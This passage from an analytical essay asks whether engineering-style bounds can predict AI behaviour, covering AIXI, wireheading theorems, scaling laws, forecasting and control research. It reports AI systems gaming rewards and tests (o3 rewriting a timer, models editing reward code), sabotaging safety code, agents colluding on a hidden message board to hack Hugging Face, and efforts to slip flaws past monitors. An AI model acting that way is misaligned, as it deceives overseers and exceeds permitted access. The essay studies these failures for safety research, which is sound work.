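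The roadmap accordingly lists its assumptions, including that a computer can reproduce whatever matters in brain activity and that only parts of the body need simulating. It suggests running small networks at several levels of detail to see when the results begin to differ, and testing the tracing software on artificial images whose true wiring is known. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obvious obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. The map is an important step, but wiring alone doesn't show how strongly every connection acts.

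### An agent defined by a formula

A different approach starts from a definition of ideal behaviour rather than from hardware. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in.

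AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and gives more weight to short programs than to long ones. In a simplified form, the value of a plan π is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q)

The sum runs over the remaining programs q. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward the plan would earn if q described the world. AIXI carries out the plan with the highest value.

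Suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program counts eight times as much. One plan earns 1 unit of reward in the world the shorter program describes and nothing in the other. A second plan earns 10 units in the world the longer program describes and nothing in the first. AIXI chooses the second plan, because its weighted reward is 10 and the first plan's is 8. AIXI needs no talent for any particular task, because it makes this calculation without error for every possible plan, using every program that fits the evidence.

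Nobody can build it, because picking out the programs that fit the evidence would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this.

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) nonetheless proposed using agents like AIXI to study the safety of future AI. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and Bill Hibbard was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. As an example of the harm autonomous software can do, they cited Knight Capital, an American firm whose automated trading programs lost it $440 million in a day in 2012. Engineers could test a program or prove things about it only once it existed. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict how whole classes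 of future agents would behave from their mathematical structure.

They acknowledged taking the idea "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition". They also described exploratory engineering as the study of ultimate limits. That description fits Lloyd's laptop better than anything in *Nanosystems*, where Drexler sought lower bounds.

They excluded AIXI itself from exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable, and relied on variants that assume the world contains a finite amount of information. A computer can in principle run these variants, and the cited results do not depend on infinite computing power. One approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man.

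Being computable is a much weaker requirement than being buildable. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ programs exactly 400 bits long, the length of 50 characters of text. Trying each one once would take more operations than Lloyd's limit for the whole universe, so a finite agent that works by brute force fails Drexler's test. Results proved about such agents may still hold for cleverer ones, but only if the proofs don't depend on exhaustive search.

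### Agents that take over their own reward

Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite a result about wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains, even in preference to eating. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agents would do much the same.

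A simple calculation, not Ring and Orseau's, shows why. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 0.6 per step for doing its job, and the most it can receive is 1. It could instead spend 1,000 steps, with no reward, trying to seize the signal. The attempt has a 0.9 chance of success. If it succeeds, the agent receives 1 at every later step, and if it fails, the agent receives nothing more. Over m steps, the expected reward is 0.6m from the job and 0.9(m − 1,000) from the attempt, so the attempt is better once the agent expects to run for more than 3,000 steps. If the chance of success were only 0.5, the job would have the higher expected reward however long the agent ran.

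The conclusion follows from the agent maximising the signal when it has a good enough opportunity, and requires no malice or faulty reasoning. Daniel Dewey reached a related result, also in 2011. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary, he showed that AIXI-like agents will in general find and alter whatever produces their rewards. If people give the rewards, the agent will try to replace those people with something more reliable.

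Not every agent behaves this way. Ring and Orseau found some types that resist, and in 2012 Hibbard identified three conditions that together avoid the problem:

1. The agent has some knowledge in advance of its environment, which may involve chance.
2. It maximises a utility function, a measure of how good a situation is, and not a reward that arrives from outside.
3. The designers define that function in terms of the agent's own internal model of the world.

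If a machine built to keep a room warm maximises the reading on a thermometer, it can succeed by holding a match to the thermometer. If it maximises the warmth of the room as represented in its model, the match doesn't help, because the model predicts a cold room with a hot thermometer. Hibbard's analogy was with people, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change what they want. His solution requires the designers to identify which part of the model represents the room, which is easy if they wrote the model but may be very hard if the agent learned it.

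Dewey's own proposal was an agent he called a value learner. It starts out unsure what people want, treats some of what it observes as evidence, and chooses the action with the best expected result across all the possibilities. Suppose a household robot is 70 per cent sure its owner wants tea. If asking is only a tenth as bad as bringing the wrong drink, the robot does better to ask than to bring tea. It gains nothing by replacing the owner with a machine that always approves, since that wouldn't change what the owner wants to drink.

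Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that designers could make such an agent learn any preferences, as long as they tell it what counts as evidence. Much of the difficulty now lies in specifying that evidence. If the agent counts every press of an approval button, it may learn the wrong thing when a cat walks across the button.

Orseau and Ring also studied agents whose memory is part of the world and open to interference. They found that in some situations the simplest random agent can outperform the most intelligent possible deterministic one. Intuitively, a rival that can tamper with an agent can exploit its next move if that move is predictable, but it can't predict a random move. This is another reason not to infer an agent's ability directly from its computing power.

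### How far such results reach

Drexler would choose a design, model it physically, give every unknown its worst plausible value and calculate a number. The agent theorems have no physical model, worst-case values or margins, and they don't bound any quantity. Like his calculations, though, they are about systems nobody has built, and anyone can check them without a laboratory. They resemble upper bounds more than lower bounds in form, because each makes a claim about every member of a class, including agents nobody has thought of.

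The missing margin matters because a theorem about a perfect maximiser may not hold for an imperfect one. In the wireheading example, an agent that expects to run for 3,100 steps earns 1,860 from the job and 1,890 from the attempt. An agent that comes within 2 per cent of the best result could choose either. Over a million steps, the job earns a third less than the attempt, so even a careless maximiser would try to seize the signal. A researcher who reported the gap between the two rewards, and how it changes with the odds of success, would provide something close to a design margin.

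Muehlhauser and Hibbard defend their use of unrealistic models by comparing it with a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, which asked how to confine a program so that it can work on someone's private data without passing the data to anyone else. They say that Lampson identified the problem using theoretical models, and that computer security researchers then worked on it. Similarly, AIXI might never lead to a useful machine but still draw attention to questions such as value learning. They also point out that AIXI was the first model of intelligence across many domains specified completely enough for formal arguments.

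This is a good defence of the research as a source of warnings. The comparison with Lampson gives less support to using the research as evidence about future AI. He was writing about programs that shared a computer, which already existed in 1973, whereas the main doubt about agents like AIXI is whether real systems belong to the same class as them.

A real AI may fall outside the class because it doesn't maximise anything consistently, or because it has learned aims that differ from the reward its makers used. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models behave as these theorems predict. A real AI is also a physical object inside the world it acts on, whereas AIXI stands outside its world and receives observations through a channel that the world cannot cut. Muehlhauser and Hibbard knew this and cited work on removing that boundary. We can't use a theorem that assumes the boundary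 to predict what an agent would do if it discovered that somebody was about to unplug it.

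## Does the method work for systems that learn their abilities?

A lower bound needs a formula P(d, u) for how well a design d performs when the unknowns have the values u. For the rod computer, Drexler could get that formula from physics, and only some of the inputs were uncertain. Someone who wants to bound a neural network's performance before training it has only a recipe, consisting of a structure, some data, a way of scoring and an amount of computation. Training turns the recipe into the network's billions of numbers, called weights. Nobody has a formula for calculating the weights from the recipe, or the network's abilities from the weights. Without P, a margin on the inputs can't provide a lower bound.

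The chips that run a neural network multiply and add as specified, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how the network responds to one particular input. But a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs 20 tokens long, so nobody can check them all. Researchers have worked out how small parts of some networks function, but not well enough to determine what a large network can do.

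### What a network can express and what training will find

Engineers can, however, write a program into a network by hand. Most language models are transformers, networks in which, at each layer, every position in a text collects information from other positions and then does a small calculation with it. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) describes a programming language whose instructions match these operations, and *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023, DeepMind) presents a compiler that turns such programs into weights. A transformer made this way can sort a list of numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, and a later layer moves the number to the place the count indicates. The network needs no training, and its makers know what every weight is for.

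In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it works as a general-purpose computer when run repeatedly on its own output.

These are lower bounds of the kind Drexler wanted. Let A(w) be a network's score on some task when its weights are w. If a hand-written set of weights w₀ scores A(w₀), then

max { A(w) : all possible weights w } ≥ A(w₀)

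But training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it may never come near w₀. The bound therefore covers what the network can express, not what training will find. The argument about superintelligent power has the same gap, between the devices that physics permits and those an AI could build.

A puzzle shows how wide the gap can be. Each of 100 switches is on or off at random, and a lamp lights when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. For any given group, an engineer can write a small network that computes whether the lamp is lit. The network counts how many of the group's switches are on. Starting from 0, it adds 1 if the count is at least one, subtracts 1 if it is at least two, adds 1 if it is at least three, and so on, so its output is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

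Training would have to find the group from examples. At each step, it changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Let s be the part of that change that depends on which group is the secret one, and let g measure how strongly the weight affects the network's output. Any two different groups light the lamp in patterns that agree on exactly half of the switch settings. The patterns are therefore like directions at right angles to each other, and the influence of one weight can't point along many of them at once. Averaged over all 2ⁿ groups of n switches,

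mean of s² = (mean of g²)/2ⁿ

With 100 switches, s is typically about 10⁻¹⁵ of g. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds off anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ of g. Even with perfect arithmetic, each step would need around 10³⁰ examples to distinguish s from sampling noise. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) proved a result of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. In their experiments, training did no better than guessing once the puzzle had 30 inputs.

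This is close to a true upper bound, because it holds for every network structure. But it covers only one way of learning, and the school method for solving simultaneous equations finds the group from little more than 100 examples. The bound also depends on the examples containing no partial clues. If they showed the lamp's state after each switch in the group, a network could learn one easy step at a time.

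Most abilities that people care about come with some clues, and nobody has proved whether a given training recipe will produce them. The only general way to show that a recipe produces an ability is to carry it out. The finished model is then a useful existence proof, but it comes too late for a method meant to look ahead.

### Rocketry, chemistry or weather

Long-range weather forecasting failed Szabo's 1994 test of mature theory. *Falsifiable design* (Szabo, 2007) gave a finer scale, taken from patent law. Patent offices accept fairly brief descriptions of software and large mechanical devices, because another engineer can predict how they will behave, but demand much more detail for inventions in chemistry and biology. Szabo thought this difference mattered even more for technologies that nobody can build yet. Mathematical proof is enough in computer science, and known laws are enough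 for orbits. Making a rocket bigger, as American engineers did between the Redstone and the Saturn, also leaves fairly small uncertainties. But once a design needs a new material or reaction, he wanted experiments.

The program that trains an AI system is ordinary software, and engineers can estimate well in advance how many chips and how much electricity it will need. The outcome of training is harder to predict. In this respect an AI system resembles Drexler's molecular factory, which Szabo described as one big chemical uncertainty surrounded by much more predictable mechanical and software engineering.

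Some outcomes of training are also much easier to predict than others. Tom McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But on questions that tested whether they could recognize that "the doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer saw the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

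So the average score was predictable in the way climate is, but the response to an unusual sentence was as hard to predict as the weather on a particular day. Unusual cases are often the ones that matter for safety. But researchers who train networks can repeat a run, change one part of it or try it at a thousandth of the size, while weather forecasters can't run the same week twice. Szabo's demand that designers list their uncertainties and propose tests for them is therefore easier to meet for a neural network than for a molecular factory.

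### Scaling laws as engineering rules

If trials at small scale predict results at large scale, designers have something like the rocket engineer's rules. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or the computing budget grows. For language models the error is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

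L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. For about the same amount of computing, the formula predicts a lower loss for a smaller model trained on more data. The team trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 60 for Gopher.

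According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), its researchers predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. That is a longer extrapolation than from the Redstone rocket to the Saturn.

Even so, scaling laws have a weaker basis than Drexler's rules. Tsiolkovsky derived his equation from the conservation of momentum, so it holds for any rocket, whereas the constants in Hoffmann's formula come from fitting a curve to one family of models and hold for others only as long as nothing important changes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a different law that also fitted their experiments, and it implied that most extra computing should go to larger models. Within two years, Chinchilla's success showed that this was bad advice.

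The uncertainty set was also too narrow. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce Hoffmann's formula and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly and that the stated error ranges were implausibly narrow. Ranges that narrow would have taken more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. A designer can get a real design margin by widening the ranges and allowing for ten times as much computing as the formula requires, but that margin would apply only to the loss.

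The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do. According to the formula, giving Chinchilla ten times as much computing lowers its loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, but we can't tell from this whether the model could then write a working program. Small improvements at each step of a task can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly if only finished tasks are measured. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task without a mistake 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time.

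According to OpenAI's report, the team also used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. But on another task, which asked whether a bet had been wise given the odds, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Pretraining on text, which these laws describe, is also no longer the only large source of progress. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning. Their curve flattens at a ceiling, and it predicted the results of a run that used 100,000 hours of chip time. But the ceiling applies only to the recipe they used, and someone may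 find a better one, as Hoffmann's team did for pretraining.

### How forecasts have done

Some researchers conclude that we can rely only on measurement and trends. This position is respectable because engineers ran steam engines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of heat. It avoids claims about how a network works inside, and we can soon check its forecasts.

Expert judgement has a poor record. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests a year ahead. They expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50.3 per cent. They expected 57 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and the result was 67.5 per cent. They were too optimistic about another test, which measured whether image software could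 withstand deliberate tampering.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency. In a tournament it held in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

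The results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, show how quickly a forecast can become out of date. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score rose from about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent by September 2026. The first score is on the original 50 problems and the second is on a corrected set of 43. Epoch's correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and wrong answer keys can lower a model's score. But even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of those and been marked wrong, its true score would still have been under 50 per cent, so most of the rise is real.

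Extrapolating a trend has worked better than judgement in at least one case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month before the report, managed tasks of about an hour. At the reported rate, the best models would manage tasks of nearly two and a half hours by November 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. The forecast fell inside that range, but the range is too wide to test it well.

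Trends have a more basic limit. Once models score nearly 100 per cent on a benchmark, it no longer measures progress, and a line through past scores can't show what happens at abilities that no test covers. A trend also isn't a lower bound, because no law requires it to continue.

A measured score, however, is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reports that Google's PaLM solved 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly. With the same weights, it solved 57 per cent when the prompt included a few examples with the working written out. A low score may therefore only show that nobody has yet found the right prompt. To use it as evidence that a model is safe, testers need a separate argument that better prompts would not have raised it.

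### Judging the product without its maker

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the method to what an AI could make, not to the AI itself. They describe modern AI as grown, not crafted, and don't claim that anyone can calculate what a training run will produce. But whether a design works doesn't depend on who thought of it, so exploratory engineering can give lower bounds on what a mind could make even if nobody understands that mind.

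The clearest example is in mathematics, where a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a formal proof, whether it was written by a careful mathematician or by a network that nobody can interpret. If the network finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts, 459 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

This works only if the checker wrongly approves far fewer proposals than the network gets right. Suppose a simulator for molecular designs wrongly approves one bad design in 1,000. If one proposal in 100 is good, about 9 per cent of the approved designs will be bad. If only one in a million is good, about 1,000 bad designs will be approved for each good one. For very hard problems, the method therefore depends almost entirely on the checker's reliability, and simulators of chemistry are much less reliable than proof checkers.

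This position also doesn't address whether an AI would want something harmful, which is the most disputed part of the argument about AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this as well as on the AI's ability to find the powerful design. They support the claim about harmful aims largely by comparison with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who enjoy sugar substitutes and use contraception. The comparison is a good reason to expect that training may produce aims nobody intended. But it is an analogy, like the one between cells and factories, and no calculation supports it.

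### Learned parts inside a designed system

Drexler proposed a way to use the method on systems that contain learned parts. Engineers would treat each network as a sealed box, control its inputs, check its outputs and design the connections between boxes. The strongest argument for this approach is that engineers routinely work this way with parts they only partly understand. For example, a bridge designer needs to know how much load a steel beam can bear but doesn't need to know where its atoms are.

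*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems, that nobody can read their contents, that companies will use them regardless, and that nobody has solved the problem of controlling them. It proposes having such a system build the smallest possible AI that can still learn well. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest complete description of a system. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the small learner would leave them out. For example, it could not deduce Chinese vocabulary from logic, so it would have to learn it from its teachers.

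People would then train copies of the learner on narrow, inspected material to make specialists. Each specialist could start every task from the same saved state, so that it would not accumulate knowledge from one job to the next. In the engineering system Drexler described, one specialist would talk to the customer and make sketches, and another would turn the request into a physical specification. Others, which would not need to know anything about people, would generate designs, test them in simulation and store the best in a catalogue.

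Limiting the size of a learner's full description limits how much information it can contain, because a file of n bits can't hold more than n bits of information, whatever its format. A learner whose full description takes 10 megabytes can't contain English Wikipedia, which takes gigabytes even when well compressed. But a size limit doesn't bound the harm the information could do, since a dangerous set of instructions may fit on a page. Drexler accepted that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world. He also wrote that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with no effective limits.

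In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea to AI in general. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, including the development of new services, and not necessarily as one agent with its own goals. He argued that people can know the scope of a network's knowledge and skills without knowing how it represents them. He wrote that skills far from a network's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, "will be reliably absent".

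His own examples still look right, but the rule has been hard to apply. A month after the report came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network trained only to predict the next word on web pages, which could answer questions, summarise articles and translate a little. Very few skills are far from the task of predicting all kinds of text. By 2023 Drexler accepted that a single general model could provide many services, but he noted that people were adapting such models to narrower roles, much as he had expected.

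The part about information has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several language models. This did not hurt the models' performance on other subjects. The models also still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, which is the usual way to undo these protections. But they could use the information if it was in the prompt, so letting them search for it would have undone much of the benefit.

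Inspecting the training material may not be enough, though. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Inspecting the lists would not have revealed this preference. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights. This suggests that Drexler's small learners should not share starting weights with the untrusted system that builds them.

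The connections between boxes can fail too. Drexler argued that designers could prevent AI systems from conspiring by using many of them, making them different from each other, hiding their actions from one another and ensuring that a conspiracy fails unless all of them join. An incident in July 2026 was an unplanned test of some of these measures. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

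Large numbers did not prevent cooperation, because the attack didn't need everyone to take part, which Drexler had listed as a condition that makes conspiracy easier. The design also assumed isolation, and that assumption turned out to be false. His list of conditions holds up fairly well, but it protects people only if engineers meet the conditions, and systems that are good at hacking can attack the barriers.

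### Did anyone predict reward hacking?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard supported studying agents through their mathematical form by citing quantum computing, where researchers worked out algorithms and error correction long before anyone had a useful machine. This is the best precedent for their approach. It worked because theorists defined a quantum computer exactly and engineers then tried to build something that met the definition. Nobody trains a language model to meet the definition of AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximiser, though training might still produce something similar. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's prediction of wireheading, in which a reward maximiser seizes its own reward signal, allows a partial test of whether it does.

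Drexler took a different view of what reinforcement learning produces. He argued that reward is a signal that tells the training program how to change the network, not something the network receives and values. After training, there may be no reward at all. He pointed out that researchers who train one agent on many games can't simply add up its scores, because the games count points differently, so they have to keep adjusting the scores to make learning work. He still thought such systems could be dangerous. For example, a program trained to move money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a fall in share prices.

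Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. If Drexler is right, models should repeat the kinds of tricks that training rewarded. If they are true reward maximisers, they should also take any new opportunity to increase their reward, whatever people tell them.

Researchers have measured this in several ways:

| Study | What the researchers did | How often models cheated |
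|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues, Anthropic, 2024 | Trained a model on tasks with easy ways to cheat, then gave it access to the code that set its reward | Edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials |
| METR, 2025 | Reviewed attempts by OpenAI's o3 at AI research tasks | 39 of 128 |
| METR, 2025 | Reviewed o3's attempts at more general software tasks | 8 of 1,087 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Gave GPT-5 coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them | 76 per cent on one set |

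METR's examples look very much like the predicted behavior. Asked to make a program faster, o3 rewrote the timer so that it always showed a quick result. In another case, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out. Cheating was more than 40 times as common on the research tasks, and METR suspected this was because the model could see their scoring code. An agent that weighs the downsides of tampering against its chance of success would also tamper more when it has better access.

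Other results fit the prediction badly. In Denison's experiment, the closest to wireheading, the model changed its own reward in only about 0.14 per cent of trials, though it could have done so in all of them. On another set of tasks, Zhong's team found that GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from above 90 per cent to about 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report contradictory tests. A pure reward maximiser would ignore such an instruction if cheating still brought more reward.

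*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat at coding tasks and also began to behave badly elsewhere. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't go on to worse behaviour. The reward was the same in both cases, so reward alone can't easily explain the difference.

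The Hugging Face agents are a more recent case, but there is no comparable rate for them. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The theory would lead us to expect an interest in the scoring program, but METR did not report that the agents took it over.

The formal work identified the right kind of failure years in advance, and one of the conditions that make it more likely. It also gave a reason to think that greater capability alone would not fix it. But it didn't predict how often models would cheat, that a sentence in the prompt could nearly stop them, or that cheating would spread to other behaviour. The general idea wasn't new either, since one of EURISKO's rules of thumb had gamed its rating decades earlier. To predict what o3 did with the timer from Ring and Orseau's theorem, a researcher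 in 2011 would have had to assume that training produces a reward maximiser, and the measurements suggest that this is only partly true.

### Assuming the ability and reasoning from there

Epoch AI assumes a billion expert-level AIs, so it doesn't have to predict what training will produce. The learned system becomes an input to the calculation, like the strength of a beam. Economists already reason this way when they estimate how fast output would grow if AI merely matched human workers, and Epoch AI notes that this work has been influential.

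The approach also lets engineers study whether AIs with the stated ability could build a molecular factory while others test whether real models have reached that ability. Neither group needs a theory of training first.

But the conclusion is relevant only if a billion AIs could be run. If each needed one H100 chip, together they would draw about 700 gigawatts, roughly 40 per cent more than average US electricity use. Assuming that many AIs therefore requires a separate argument that enough power stations and chip factories could be built. Nobody has managed a workforce that large either. The world has about nine million full-time researchers, and there is no evidence on how much faster a hundred times as many would complete one project.

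Epoch's AIs are experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, but the gaps that remain could be serious. Epoch AI accepts that AI abilities may be uneven in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose a project needs 200 distinct skills, and the AIs have an independent 1 per cent chance of lacking each one. On average they will lack two, and the chance that they have all 200 is about 13 per cent. People could supply the missing skills, but those parts of the project would then proceed at human speed.

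Epoch's inference from expert-level AIs to much smarter ones is right about what the smarter AIs could do. But it assumes that they would do the work they were given, or work towards the same thing for reasons of their own. The inference would fail if an AI deliberately did badly at a task, or if people switched it off because they no longer trusted it.

Researchers can also treat an AI's intentions as unknown and assume the worst. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and assumed that it was trying to insert hidden flaws. A weaker model that they trusted looked for the flaws, with limited help from people. Other team members acted on GPT-4's behalf and tried to find the best way to get flaws past the checks.

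This is probably the nearest anyone has come to a Drexler-style worst case for a learned system. It replaces a theory of what the AI wants with a conservative assumption, and measures the rest. Its weak point is the search for attacks. A claim that the checks will hold has to cover every strategy the AI might use, including those nobody has thought of, but the attacks in the experiment came from people. That may be good enough for a model no cleverer than its testers. For a superintelligence, the best attack that people found would be as poor a guide to the worst possible one as Freitas's smallest replicator was to the smallest that could exist.
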